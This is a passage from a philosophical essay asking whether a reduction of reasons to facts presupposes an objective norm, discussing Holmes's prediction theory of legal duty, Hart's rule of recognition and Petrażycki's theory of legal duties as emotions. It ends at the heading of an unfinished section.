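# Must a reduction of reasons to facts presuppose an objective norm?

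## The argument and the terms it uses

Reductionism about norms is the view that facts about duties and reasons are nothing over and above facts we can describe without normative words such as "ought", "duty" or "reason". Such theories have a long history in the philosophy of law. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes treated a legal duty as a prediction of what the courts will do, and in the 1900s the Polish legal theorist Leon Petrażycki traced legal duties to emotions that move people to act. In ethics, reductionist theories usually appeal to facts about what a person wants.

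Critics object that the reductionist always leaves one norm unreduced. They usually mean the instrumental norm that one ought to take the necessary means to one's ends. The legal philosopher Bartosz Brożek (2017), in *On the naturalisation of law*, argues along these lines that the reduction of norms to facts is "always only partial". If he is right, a theory meant to explain duties by facts alone depends on a duty it has not explained.

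An everyday case shows why a reduction of reasons to facts might seem to presuppose an objective norm. A woman is leaving the house under a dark sky, and her brother says, "You ought to carry an umbrella." A reductionist overhears them and says this means only "If you go without one, you will get wet and dislike it." The translation contains nothing mysterious, since a forecaster could predict the rain and a psychologist the dislike. But the woman asks, "Why does my disliking it matter to what I should do?"

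If the reductionist answers that she ought to avoid what she dislikes, he has used "ought", the word he set out to do without. If he answers that people do avoid what they dislike, he may well be right, but he hasn't told her what to do, which is what she asked. He can also reply that for her to have a reason to carry the umbrella just is for the umbrella to spare her something she dislikes, and that anyone who grants the dislike and still asks why it matters has misunderstood his claim. Much of the dispute is about whether this last reply answers her question or refuses to answer it.

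### Reasons, and what it takes to reduce them

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves anyone. A motivating reason is what in fact moves an agent to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who brings in a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce obesity among children counts in favour of it, and may also be what moves her. A corrupt minister might instead act because the tax will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which moves her without favouring the tax. The two can come apart completely. Othello kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never happened, so the thing that moved him was no reason for the killing at all. (The encyclopedia adds a finer distinction here: the supposed infidelity motivates Othello, while his believing in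 it explains what he did.)

A complete account of what moves people to carry umbrellas would not settle what counts in favour of carrying one. Brożek makes this point against Petrażycki in *Some Remarks on the Naturalization of Law*. According to Brożek, Petrażycki explained how legal norms motivate people but did not address whether those norms are objective reasons.

A reduction of reasons has to say, without using normative words, what it is for a fact to count in favour of an action. Identifying the fact is not enough. In *The Metaphysics of Reasons*, Jonas Olson observes that philosophers of very different persuasions agree that reasons are facts, often ordinary ones. For example, the fact that it will rain is a reason to carry an umbrella. They disagree about the relation of counting in favour that holds between the rain and carrying the umbrella, which Olson calls the reason relation.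 Some philosophers think this relation cannot be reduced, because the idea of a reason is too basic to explain in other terms. Others attempt a reduction. On a simple desire-based account, a reason to do something is a fact that helps to explain why doing it would achieve something one desires. *Explaining Reasons* offers a different reduction, on which a normative reason is an explanation of why acting would be good in some way, where "good" means good relative to some end.

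These accounts hold that reasons exist and say what they are. Eliminativism holds that there are no duties or normative reasons, only talk about them, which can be explained. Olson describes such a view under the name error theory: people who call something a reason mean to attribute a real property to it, but nothing has that property, so every such judgement is false. In the umbrella example, the reductionist tells the woman that her brother spoke truly and explains what made his statement true, while the eliminativist tells her that he spoke falsely and explains why people talk that way. The reductionist is like a chemist who says that water is H2O without denying that water exists, and the eliminativist is like a historian who explains why people believed in witches.

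An objection to reductionism may not apply to eliminativism, and vice versa. Suppose the woman enjoys getting wet but has promised to keep a small child dry on the way to school. Then she ought to carry the umbrella even though she would not dislike the rain, so the reductionist's translation fails. This doesn't affect the eliminativist, who offered no translation. Someone might also object that without any "ought" there is no such thing as good advice, and no sense in which the woman ought to believe the forecast. This objection applies only to the eliminativist, because the reductionist agrees that she ought to believe it and has a view about what this amounts to. Brożek's opponent in the 2017 article holds both that there are no duties and that all duties reduce to facts, and these claims need different replies.

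### Two senses of "objective"

In the question about reduction, an objective norm is one that binds a person whatever that person wants or believes. This leaves open how independent of human attitudes the norm must be. Brożek (2013) distinguishes two senses of "objective" in *O Normatywności prawa. Odpowiedź Sylwii Wojtczak*, a reply to a critic of his book on the normativity of law. In the stronger sense, something is objective if it does not depend at all on how people conceive of the world. In the weaker sense, it is objective if it does not depend on any particular individual's convictions, although it may depend on views that a community shares. The rule about which side of the road to drive on is objective only in the weaker sense, because it binds a driver who thinks it silly but would lapse if everyone in the country changed their minds.

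Brożek adopts the weaker sense for his own theory and accepts that a norm can then be both objective and relative. A legal rule may be a reason for action according to an economic theory of law but not according to a rival theory. Anyone who accepts the economic theory has to count the rule as a reason, whatever else he thinks. The choice of sense affects how much a critic has to prove. If the umbrella theorist relies on his community's standards of sensible conduct, he relies on an objective norm in the weaker sense. He could reply that those standards are themselves facts about the community. Olson notes that even philosophers who hold that the reason relation is irreducible explain the rules of grammar and chess in this way, by facts about human conventions. A critic would have to prove more to show that the theorist relies on a norm that no community made.

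Appealing to what the woman wants does not settle the matter either. Her dislike of getting wet is a fact about her mind, but the norm that people ought to avoid what they dislike, if there is one, need not depend on her mind. Olson makes the same distinction when he points out that a headache, which is plainly mental, can be a reason to offer someone an aspirin, while the relation that makes it a reason may be independent of minds. Similarly, what the instrumental norm requires of a person varies with her ends, but its defenders hold that it applies to her whatever those ends are.

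The word "objective" also has a separate use that can cause confusion. Philosophers distinguish objective reasons, the facts an informed adviser would take into account, from subjective reasons, which rest on what the agent believes. If the forecast is wrong and the day stays dry, the woman had a subjective reason to carry the umbrella but perhaps no objective one. This distinction concerns information and does not settle the question about objective norms.

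### Taking the means to one's ends

In *Instrumental Rationality*, Jonathan Way describes the ordinary idea that people are instrumentally rational when they take necessary and effective means to their ends, and irrational when they fail to. For example, someone who has decided to give up smoking would do well to stop buying cigarettes. This idea can be understood as a description or as a norm. Descriptive instrumental rationality is the factual claim that an agent tends to choose what serves its ends. Economists express this by saying that people behave as if they maximised a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. The instrumental norm is that people ought to choose the means to their ends.

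The two readings differ over what is at fault when someone does not fit the claim. The woman hates getting wet, knows that it will rain, and sees the umbrella by the door, but leaves without it. If the claim was a description, it is wrong and a psychologist should amend it, whereas if it was a norm, she is at fault. A reductionist is free to use the description, because it is one more fact, but it remains open whether the description can serve the purpose for which the critic invokes the norm.

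The norm is hard to state accurately. Way points out that a person whose end calls for wicked or crazy means ought not to take them, so "if you have an end, you ought to take the means" cannot be quite right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) distinguishes what a person ought to do from what would make her attitudes coherent. In its example, a woman wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin. Her plan to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it fits her aims and beliefs, but on a theory that ties reasons to her actual circumstances, she has no reason to carry it out. Philosophers disagree about whether a person always ought to be coherent. On one view that the encyclopedia reports, coherence is a standard of proper functioning, like good eyesight, and a person can fall short of it on a given occasion without having had any reason to meet it.

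Anyone who thinks that the instrumental norm is the only one left over faces a further difficulty. A principle that only transmits reasons from ends to means cannot give us any reasons unless there are already reasons for some ends. The woman raised this issue when she asked why her dislike should count. She did not doubt that umbrellas keep people dry, or ask why one should take the means to staying dry. So the umbrella theorist may be relying on two norms, one about means and one that makes the woman's dislikes worth attending to.

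### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the general form of the argument is short.

1. The theorist reduces a class of norms to facts.
2. He offers those facts for use, to somebody who has to decide what to do.
3. Using the facts well presupposes a norm, for instance the instrumental norm.
4. Either he reduces that norm to facts in its turn or he does not.
5. If he does not, his reduction is partial.
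6. If he does, he has new facts to offer, and the question of what norm governs their use returns.

The critic concludes that the reduction either stops before it has reduced every reason to facts or never ends. In the umbrella case, the theorist might try to reduce "you ought to avoid what you dislike" to "people who avoid what they dislike are more contented." The woman can then ask why contentment matters, and the theorist faces the same problem again.

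The second premise does not hold of every reduction. A linguist might propose the umbrella translation as a claim about what "ought" means in English, without advising anyone. The premise fits Holmes better, because he addressed his predictions to a "bad man" who wants to know what will happen to him if he breaks the law.

The third premise depends largely on what "well" means. If using the forecast well means using it in a way that gets the woman what she wants, whether she does so is a question of fact. If it means using it as she should, a norm is present, but the critic then has to show that the theorist is committed to this stronger reading. "Norm" is also ambiguous. Stephen Finlay (2019), in *Defining Normativity*, argues that philosophers use "normative" in several senses without noticing. They apply it sometimes to language and sometimes to facts, and the sense may be merely formal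 or more robust. Derek Parfit, whom Olson discusses, similarly separated what a rule requires from what someone has a reason to do. A reductionist can admit that people who use forecasts follow rules, as chess players do, but deny that this concedes anything about irreducible reasons.

The sixth premise assumes that each reduction raises a new question. The theorist who holds to the reduction denies this. On his view, a single account of what reasons consist in covers the umbrella case, the norm about dislikes and the norm about means at once, and there are no new facts for a further norm to govern.

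### Three charges that are easy to run together

The charge of partial reduction is that a theory reduces some duties and leaves others unreduced without explanation. If the charge is sound, the theorist must explain the distinction. It does not follow that his reductions are false or that the remaining norm is irreducible, since he may not have tried to reduce it yet. Some partial reductions are not arbitrary. For example, those who explain chess by convention but hold that reasons are irreducible do say how the two differ.

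A regress is a series in which each norm needs a further norm to explain why it binds. Some endless series are harmless. If it is raining, then it is true that it is raining, and true that this is true, and so on, but the rain does not depend on anyone completing the series. The series of norms is a problem only if each norm gets its authority over people from the next. In that case nobody can complete an explanation of norms by citing more norms, and this counts against believers in objective norms as much as against reductionists. The regress does not show that the series must end in an objective norm.

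A related puzzle goes back to Lewis Carroll, whose Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses to draw the conclusion, however many premises Achilles adds. The encyclopedia describes a practical version, in which someone has an end and believes that a certain means is necessary, but does not intend the means because she does not apply instrumental rationality to her ends. Giving her the further end of being instrumentally rational does not help, since she will not apply instrumental rationality to that end either. Some philosophers conclude that instrumental rationality has a special status. A reductionist could use the case against his critic by concluding that what such a person lacks is not another norm.

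A performative contradiction is a conflict between what a speaker asserts and what the act of asserting it requires. A man who says aloud "I am not speaking" commits one. According to the critic, so does a philosopher who argues that there are no norms, because arguing relies on rules about what supports what. This charge is aimed at the eliminativist, who denies that norms exist. It does not apply to a reductionist who accepts that rules of argument exist and thinks they consist in facts. Even against the eliminativist, the charge would prove only that he cannot consistently argue for his view. The view could still be true, just as "I am not speaking" was true of the man before he spoke. Moreover, the norms that arguing relies on are rules of inference and evidence, and it would take a further argument to get from those to a norm about umbrellas, or about means and ends in general.

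## Holmes in 1897: legal duty as a prediction

Whether a reduction of duties to facts relies on a further norm depends partly on what the theorist wants people to do with the facts, and Holmes was unusually open about that. He was a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts when he gave the address *The Path of the Law*, which the *Harvard Law Review* printed in 1897. He told his audience that they were studying "a well-known profession", not a mystery. People pay lawyers, he said, because judges command the force of the state and clients want to know when they risk facing it. He concluded that the object of legal study is to predict when courts will use that force.

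He then applied this to rights and duties. He called a legal duty "nothing but a prediction" that a court will make someone suffer in some way for doing or failing to do something. Holmes thought that theorists got the order wrong when they treated the duty as existing first and the penalty as added afterwards. He defined the law as prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, "and nothing more pretentious".

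When Holmes called a legal duty a prediction, he presumably meant that a statement about someone's legal duty is true or false depending on what courts will do. The duty can't quite be the prediction itself, because lawyers sometimes predict wrongly, and a lawyer's mistake doesn't give his client a new duty. Brożek restates the view in terms of what courts will do, though he admits that he simplifies it. The norm "Do not harm others" becomes "If x harms y, then the court will order x to redress the damage."

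The predictions are general. Holmes observed that a lawyer doesn't mention that his client wore a white hat when making a contract, because the lawyer foresees that the courts will act the same way whatever the client wore. Statutes and textbooks put the predictions in general form so that people can remember them.

### The bad man

To keep law apart from morality, Holmes asked his audience to look at the law as a "bad man" would. The bad man "cares only for the material consequences" of his conduct. He gives no weight to the ethical rules his neighbours believe in, but he wants to keep his money and stay out of jail, so he has as much reason as anyone to find out what the courts will do. The good man finds his reasons for action in his conscience, whether or not the law requires the same thing.

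Holmes used the bad man to test legal distinctions. A company that takes land under a statute must pay fair value, and so must a man who wrongfully takes goods and can't return them. We call the first taking lawful and the second wrongful, but Holmes asked what difference this makes to someone who cares only about the consequences to himself. He could think of only two further disadvantages that the law attaches to the wrongful act: a contract to do a prohibited act is unlawful, and a wrongdoer who pays all the damages can't recover a share from his accomplices. He thought both rules were minor and could be abolished without much disturbance. He made the same point about fines and taxes, since a fine costs the bad man no more than a tax of the same amount.

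This does not mean that Holmes admired the bad man. He called the law "the witness and external deposit of our moral life" and asked his listeners to be indifferent to "other and greater things" only "for the moment". *The Path of the Law* reduces legal duties to predictions, and perhaps only legal duties. It does not reduce all normative reasons, since Holmes did not try to reduce the good man's reasons.

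### What a contract commits one to

Holmes's clearest example is contract law. At common law, he said, the duty to keep a contract means a prediction that you must pay damages if you don't keep it, "and nothing else". He cited the seventeenth-century judge Edward Coke, who refused to let a court force a man to grant a lease he had promised, on the ground that the man had intended to keep the choice between granting the lease and paying damages. Holmes admitted that this went further than courts should go in his own day. He also admitted that in a few cases courts of equity, which could order people to act instead of merely making them pay, would imprison a person who disobeyed. He saw some logical justification for speaking of a duty in those cases, but he didn't want to build a general theory on the exception.

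Holmes thought that contracts often bind people to things that neither party intended. Suppose two people sign a contract for a lecture without naming a date. One thinks the lecture must be given within a week, and the other thinks it can be given whenever the lecturer is ready. A court then decides that it must be given within a reasonable time. Someone could have worked out the lecturer's duty by studying how courts read such contracts, but not by asking what the parties had in mind.

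An invented case shows how the bad man would use such knowledge. A merchant has promised to sell barley to a brewer. Before delivery, another buyer offers her 3,000 more. Her lawyer estimates a 0.8 chance that a court will make her pay 2,000 in damages and 500 in costs if she breaks the contract. Breaking it is then worth 3,000 − 0.8 × 2,500 = 1,000 to her on average. If the brewer's losses would raise the damages to 5,000, breaking it is worth 3,000 − 0.8 × 5,500 = −1,400.

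| Step | Damages of 2,000 | Damages of 5,000 | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from selling elsewhere | 3,000 | 3,000 | Prediction about the market |
| Damages plus costs | 2,500 | 5,500 | Prediction about the court |
| Chance of having to pay | 0.8 | 0.8 | Prediction about the court |
| Average worth of breach | 1,000 | −1,400 | Arithmetic |
| What she does | Breaks the contract | Keeps the contract | Choice |

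With damages of 2,000, the merchant hardly needs the average, because she gains 3,000 if she escapes payment and 500 if she doesn't. With damages of 5,000, she either gains 3,000 or loses 2,500, so the chance of having to pay matters. Breach would again be profitable on average if her lawyer lowered that chance below about 0.55. The average also ignores how she feels about risk, which decision theorists try to account for by using utilities instead of sums of money.

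Only the last row of the table contains a choice. The other rows imply that breach will on average bring her more money when damages are 2,000 and less when they are 5,000, but not that she will break the contract or keep it, let alone that she ought to. If we add that she always does what pays best, we can predict her behaviour. To advise her, we seem to need either the norm that she ought to take the means to her ends or an account of what it is for her to have a reason. Holmes supplied neither, and he may not have needed to for his purposes, since the bad man already wants to keep his money when he comes to the lawyer, who tells him what will cost him money.

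Suppose the merchant's chance of having to pay were 0.3 because few people had witnessed her promise. Most lawyers would say that she had the same duty as before and a better chance of getting away with breaking it. If her duty is the same thing as the prospect of having to pay, it is hard to see how they could be right.

### The man who bribed the court

H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, pressed this difficulty in *The Concept of Law* (1961), in a passage that Brożek quotes. Hart argued that we can say without contradiction that a man had an obligation to report for military service but had no chance of suffering for failing to, because he had fled abroad or bribed the police or the court. He added that people say such things and others understand them. If having an obligation meant being likely to suffer for disobedience, the statement would be a contradiction.

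The merchant could also bribe the judge. Her chance of having to pay would fall from 0.8 to zero, breach would be worth the full 3,000, and on a simple version of Holmes's view she would no longer have any duty to the brewer. But the brewer would say that she had a duty and paid to escape the consequences. Even the merchant would probably agree, since she paid the bribe because she expected to lose the case.

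Holmes could answer that his predictions are about how courts treat cases of a given kind, and that he never meant them to cover a corrupt judge. The lawyer could then leave the bribe out of his account of the case, as he leaves out the white hat. But he leaves out the hat because it doesn't affect what the court will do, and a bribe does. To exclude the bribe, Holmes would have to distinguish judges applying the law from judges paid to ignore it, and it is not obvious how he could do that without mentioning the rules judges are supposed to follow. Perhaps he could count only what most courts do most of the time. But the merchant's duty would then be a fact about other people's cases, and a bad man with a bribed judge wants to know what will happen in his own.

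### The judge's own question

A different objection concerns the judge. Haack (2005), in *On Legal Pragmatism*, accepted that a lawyer advising the bad man may well be trying to predict what a judge would decide, but thought it "ludicrous" to suppose that the judge is doing so. If the judge in the brewer's case asked her clerk what the law required, and the clerk replied that it was whatever she was about to decide, the answer would not help her decide.

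A judge in a lower court might try to predict whether a higher court would overturn her ruling, but the judges of the highest court have no higher court to predict. They could try to predict their own ruling, but the prediction would depend on a decision they had not yet made.

Hart (1961) had explained this problem in *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of the same book. When a judge says that a rule is valid, she recognises that it passes her court's tests for what counts as law. Her statement is "not a prophecy of but part of the reason for" her decision. Hart thought the predictive theory more plausible when private people say that a rule is valid, because they often withdraw the statement if a court disagrees. But people withdraw statements for several reasons, so withdrawing one doesn't show that it was a false prediction.

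Hart also explained why people hold the theory. In his view, they think a statement of legal validity must either be a prediction of official behaviour or attribute a mysterious, unobservable property, and they prefer the prediction. He agreed that someone who calls a rule valid normally takes for granted that the courts are working and that people generally obey the law. But what she takes for granted need not be what she means. For example, a Russian exile who claimed his estate under the Tsar's laws knew that no Soviet court would enforce them.

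### Whether Holmes was defining anything

Holmes's defenders reply that these objections are aimed at a project he never undertook. Brożek, who does not defend the theory, grants that appealing to ordinary usage is a weak objection to Holmes, because Holmes was contesting that usage. Holmes knew that people think a duty exists whether or not anyone will enforce it, and he thought this confused them. He even wondered whether banishing every word of moral significance from the law would be a gain.

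In *Pragmatism, Holism, and the Concept of Law*, Dyrda argues that Holmes wasn't analysing the concept of law. Following the philosopher Morton White, he points to Holmes's complaint about writers who look for "a useless quintessence of all systems, instead of an accurate anatomy of one". On this reading, Holmes wanted to help practitioners navigate the law of their own courts, and critics such as Hart mistook his advice for an answer to their question about the nature of law.

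Much in the text supports this. Holmes said he was laying down principles for people who want to use the law "as the instrument of their business". Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, also connects Holmes's theory of law with his ideas about legal practice, and thinks a taste for radical rhetoric led Holmes to overstate his intended conclusions. But Holmes did say what a legal duty is and what he meant by the law, and near the end of the address he recommended having "an accurate notion of what you mean" by law, right and duty. *The Descending Trail* (1997), a lecture in the *Florida Law Review*, treats the address as a mature expression of Holmes's understanding of law, and counts the prediction theory and the bad man's perspective among its leading ideas.

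The reply also weakens the case for treating Holmes's view as a reduction. If he was only advising practitioners, he may be right that they should attend to what courts will do, but that doesn't bear on whether duties are facts about what courts will do. A doctor who advises a patient to watch his temperature hasn't said that an infection is a temperature. If Holmes was recommending that we stop using "duty" in the ordinary way, his view is closer to eliminativism than to a reduction. He would then have to show only that lawyers can do without the ordinary idea of duty, not that the merchant's duty to the brewer disappears with the bribe.

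Neither version of the reply fully answers the objection about judges. Haack's point is about what a judge does in deciding a case, and it would stand even if everyone adopted Holmes's vocabulary. Hart, too, was doing more than defending usage. The memoir *H. L. A. Hart (1907-1992)* describes him as interested in language for what it shows about law as a social institution, not as an end in itself. He did admire how Holmes wrote, and said that when Holmes was wrong he was "always wrong clearly" (quoted in Kramer 2018, *H.L.A. Hart*).

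### Hart's rule of recognition

Hart wanted an account of law that included the judge's point of view without bringing in anything mysterious. He distinguished internal statements from external ones. An umpire who calls "Out" in cricket makes an internal statement, because he is applying rules he accepts. A visitor who says "In England they treat that as out" makes an external statement, because he is reporting that other people accept those rules. Hart thought the predictive theory's mistake was to treat the judge's internal statements as external ones.

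Hart illustrated his alternative with a by-law made by Oxfordshire County Council. The by-law is valid because the council made it under powers that a minister gave it in an order. The order is valid because a statute allowed the minister to make it. The statute is valid because whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. This rule about Parliament provides the test for the validity of other rules, but no further rule provides a test for it. Hart called the ultimate rule of a legal system its rule of recognition.

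Hart denied that lawyers have to assume without proof that this last rule, the rule of recognition, is valid. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen had held a similar view. As Brożek explains, Kelsen ended the chain with a Basic Norm that lawyers presuppose and that he was willing to call a fiction. Hart thought it misleading to talk of an assumption. We don't assume that the standard metre bar in Paris is a metre long, because it is what we measure other things against. Similarly, the rule of recognition is neither valid nor invalid. Hart said its existence is "a matter of fact". Officials use and accept the rule, and anyone can find out that they do by watching how courts identify the law.

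Accepting a rule involves more than having a habit. *In Defense of the Practice Theory* gives the example of Americans who regularly eat meat, although no rule requires them to. Hart thought that when people accept a rule, they treat a pattern of behaviour as a standard and criticise those who depart from it. He required this attitude only of officials. On his view, a legal system exists when citizens generally obey the rules, from whatever motive, and officials accept the tests for identifying those rules as common standards for all officials.

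Hart's theory therefore has a place for the bad man, who can be one of the citizens who obey only because they fear the penalty. Hart allowed that a society might contain very few citizens of any other kind, though he thought such a society would be "deplorably sheeplike". But the judges can't all be bad men in their official work. If each of them merely followed the rule about Parliament for his own part and saw nothing wrong when the others ignored it, the system would lose its unity, and citizens might face contradictory orders from different courts. The merchant's lawyer can estimate the probability of her having to pay because judges are mostly doing something other than making predictions.

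### Whether Hart reduced law to fact

Hart's chain of validity ends in a fact about what officials do and accept, which looks like a reduction. Brożek classifies Hart's theory as a "refined reductionism", on which legal facts supervene on social facts: two possible worlds could not differ in their law without also differing in some social fact. This claim is weaker than Holmes's, because it doesn't equate any particular legal duty with any particular fact. It is also weaker than the claim that duties are nothing over and above social facts. Calling Hart a reductionist on this ground alone would be a loose use of the word, since many people who reject reductions accept supervenience.

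Some of Hart's remarks support a reduction to facts, and others count against it. He said that the existence of the rule of recognition is a matter of fact, and that facts about how officials behave would settle any doubt about it. He also refused to choose between calling the rule "law" and calling it "fact", since an observer can report that officials use it and an official can use it to decide a case. But he insisted that a judge who calls a statute valid doesn't mean that officials accept some rule, though a reductionist about meaning would have to say that she does.

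One way to reconcile these remarks is to say that Hart reduced the existence of the ultimate rule to social facts but did not reduce what judges say when they apply it. Another is to read him as an expressivist, who thinks that normative statements express attitudes instead of describing facts. On that reading, the judge expresses her acceptance of the rule when she calls the statute valid, and the theorist need only describe her attitude. Kramer discusses in his book whether Hart held such a view, and stresses that Hart aimed to describe and explain legal institutions, not to justify them.

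Some philosophers doubt that social facts are enough even for a rule to exist. *In Defense of Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules* reports that G. J. Warnock devised a case in which a group meets Hart's conditions but has no rule, and that most philosophers who discuss the problem in print take this to refute Hart's account. Standing back from the kerb of a busy road raises the same problem. People generally do it, and they may well criticise a friend who doesn't, but for being careless rather than for breaking a rule. If such cases succeed, a rule requires something more than practice and acceptance. That could be a further social fact, such as the group's treating the practice itself as a reason, so the counterexample doesn't show that the missing element must be an irreducible norm.

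Once we have established that English officials treat Acts of Parliament as law, we can still ask whether the arrangement does more good than harm, and whether anyone has a moral obligation to support it. Hart deliberately left these questions unanswered, which he considered different in kind from questions about validity. His rule of recognition therefore stops one regress, in which each legal rule gets its validity from a higher one, but it doesn't explain why the merchant should care that her contract is legally binding. It neither refutes nor supports the view that explaining this requires an objective norm.

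### The duty to weigh social advantage

Holmes's view of what judges do is hard to reconcile with his account of duty as a prediction. He thought that judges can't reach their decisions by logic alone. A judge can always read an unstated condition into a contract, for example, but she does so because of some belief about the practice of the community or some opinion about policy. Judges then present the result as if they had deduced it. He complained that they had failed to recognise adequately "their duty of weighing considerations of social advantage". He called this duty "inevitable" and said that when judges avoid such considerations, the real grounds of their judgments remain unspoken and often unconscious.

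This reads naturally as a claim about a real duty, since Holmes said that judges had failed at something and he plainly wanted them to do better. Elsewhere in the address he called it "revolting" to have no better reason for a rule than that people laid it down in the time of Henry IV, and he held that a body of law is more rational when lawyers can say what end each rule serves and why that end is desirable. It would be strange to translate the duty into the kind of prediction he gave the bad man, because no court was going to fine or imprison a judge for neglecting social advantage. If the duty is real, then, it isn't a legal duty in Holmes's sense, and he needs some other account of it. Brożek reads the passage this way and bases his charge of partial reduction against Holmes on that reading.

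The word "inevitable" suggests another reading, because we don't usually say that people have a duty to do what they can't help doing. Holmes may have meant that judges weigh social advantage whether or not they admit it, so that "duty" is only a name for an inescapable part of their job. His examples fit this reading. He suspected that fear of socialism among the comfortable classes had influenced judges in America and England without their noticing. He also described a "concealed, half conscious battle" over whether employers should pay for injuries to their workers when they had not been negligent. On this reading, he was describing how judges behave, which could even help a lawyer predict their decisions.

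The descriptive reading explains why Holmes says that judges weigh social advantage, but it doesn't easily explain his complaint about them. If judges already weigh social advantage, their failure is that they don't recognise it and do it openly, and Holmes clearly thought that they should. He could have defended this with another prediction. He expected that judges who had learned to consider social advantage explicitly "sometimes would hesitate where now they are confident", because they would see that they were taking sides on disputed questions. That gives a judge a motive to change if she would rather not take sides without knowing it. A judge who didn't mind doing so would learn from Holmes what she was doing, but might reasonably ask him what was wrong with it.

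Even if Holmes believed in a real duty here, it need not have been one that holds independently of what any community thinks. He said that an evolutionist would hesitate to claim universal validity for his social ideals, and would be content to prove them "best for here and now". A duty to pursue such ideals could bind a judge who personally disliked them and still depend on the society she served. It would then be an objective norm only in the weaker of the senses Brożek distinguishes, and Holmes could try to explain it by facts about the community, though not by predictions of what courts will do.

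## Petrażycki in the 1900s: legal duty as an emotion

Leon Petrażycki (1867–1931) looked for legal duties in the minds of people who feel bound, whereas Holmes had looked for them in the future conduct of courts. In Petrażycki's theory, Holmes's bad man isn't having a legal experience at all if he thinks only of the penalty a court might impose. Petrażycki taught the history of legal philosophy in St Petersburg and, after the Russian revolution, held a chair in the sociology of law in Warsaw. His main books on law and morality came out in Russian between 1905 and 1910.

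Petrażycki thought that jurists had never built a science because they borrowed their concepts from practical life. The concept of a vegetable, for example, is useful to cooks but not to botanists. He also wanted a theory to cover exactly the things it is true of. Volumes of true statements about ten-gram cigars, such as that they fall when dropped, would be a parody of science because the statements hold of everything that has weight. He thought that definitions of law as the rules a state enforces were too narrow in the same way. Fittipaldi, in *Leon Petrażycki's Theory of Law*, stresses that Petrażycki chose his definitions to serve general theories, not to report how people use words, so like Holmes he would not have minded that lawyers talk differently.

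### Emotions as a fourth class of mental events

Psychologists who followed Kant divided mental life into knowing, feeling and willing. Petrażycki thought this division was incomplete. He classed sensations and feelings as passive, because something happens to us when we see a colour or feel pleasure, and acts of will as active. Hunger is both, because a hungry person undergoes something and also feels a drive to eat. Petrażycki put such two-sided experiences in a separate class and called them emotions or "impulsions". His emotions include hunger and thirst, which we wouldn't ordinarily call emotions. Woleński (2018), in *O teorii i filozofii prawa Leona Petrażyckiego*, adds that Petrażycki took emotions to be the oldest part of the mind, from which sensation, feeling and will later developed.

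An emotion either draws us towards something or drives us away from it. The smell of a roast draws a hungry man, and the smell of rotten meat repels him. Some emotions come with their own kind of action. Northrop (1956) explains in *Petrazycki's Psychological Jurisprudence* that hunger leads more or less automatically to getting food and eating it. Other emotions, which Petrażycki called "blanket" emotions, can drive any conduct, and what they make us do depends on the action we have in mind. The sense of duty is a blanket emotion, so it can move one person to pay his rent and another to fast.

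### How an imagined act becomes a motive

In Petrażycki's account of motivation, a person imagines an act, the image arouses an emotion, and the image and emotion together are a motive for doing the act or avoiding it. He wrote that when he imagined taking part in a fraud, he felt much as he did when he thought of eating rotten meat or touching a snake.

Petrażycki described an honest man who is offered money to commit perjury. Either the thought of perjury repels him so strongly that the money never tempts him, or it tempts him but the repulsion is stronger. Fittipaldi points out that Petrażycki didn't claim such emotions always overcome temptation. A less honest man might commit the perjury and regret it.

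Petrażycki identified ethical emotions mostly by how they feel. They seem to come from a source outside our everyday selves, as if a voice were addressing us, and we experience them as an obstacle to doing what we like. They have a "mystic-authoritative character", with a tinge of fear.

The same words can therefore express different states of mind. Suppose a clerk alone with a cash box thinks, "One should not steal." If theft strikes him as ugly, his judgement is aesthetic. If he is thinking of prison, it is what Petrażycki called a judgement of "worldly prudence and calculation". It is ethical only if the thought of stealing itself repels him in the way just described. The bad man's reasoning is entirely prudential, so for Petrażycki it involves no legal duty, even though Holmes took it as the best guide to legal duty.

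On this psychology, as Northrop describes it, people who act from duty are acting because of something that is or was the case, not in order that something may happen. He reports that Petrażycki rejected theories that treat every ethical or legal norm as a matter of purposes. If Petrażycki was right, a reductionist who translates every duty into advice about getting what one wants has misdescribed how people are moved. Whether anyone ought to be moved by duty in this way is a further question.

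Petrażycki relied mainly on introspection, though Dąbrowski (2018), in *Genesis and Nature of Moral and Legal Norms*, notes that he also recommended observing behaviour and collecting other people's accounts of their experiences. Later writers have found the psychology dated. Witold Rudziński complained, according to Fittipaldi, that Petrażycki never explained where ethical emotions come from. Fittipaldi suggests analysing them into more familiar ones, such as guilt, shame and indignation. That would change the psychology, but the theory would still explain duties by what people feel when they think of an act.

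### Being bound, and being bound to someone

Petrażycki called both morality and law "ethical", and distinguished them by whether a person who feels bound to do something also feels that someone else is entitled to it. A Christian who turns the other cheek may feel strongly that he has to, but he doesn't think the man who struck him has a right to strike him again, so his duty is moral. An employer who feels that he must pay his servant normally also feels that the servant can claim the money, so his duty is legal.

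For Petrażycki, whether a duty is legal or moral depends on how people experience it, not on the kind of act it requires. He imagined people who felt that a beggar had a right to their alms but that a servant had no claim to his wages. In his terms, they would have a legal duty to the beggar and only a moral one to the servant.

He thought the distinction explained some familiar features of law. A creditor mainly wants his money, so if the debtor's cousin pays, the debt is settled. The cousin can't discharge the debtor's moral duties in the same way, because morality concerns what the person himself does.

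The definition covers many things that no court would call law. Cotterrell (2015), in *Leon Petrażycki and Contemporary Socio-Legal Studies*, mentions that a contract with the Devil can create law in the mind of someone who believes he has made one. The rules of chess and the rights a child ascribes to her doll are also law under this definition.

Critics have objected that Petrażycki had debts and contracts in mind and that other duties don't fit. If a law forbids people to pollute a river, for example, it isn't clear who is entitled to their restraint. Fittipaldi replies that only observation can settle this. Some people may feel that they owe it to the state, others to God, and others to nobody, in which case their duty is moral. The reply is consistent, but it means that we can't tell from reading a statute whether it has given anyone a legal duty in Petrażycki's sense.

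### Norms, and the facts people trace them to

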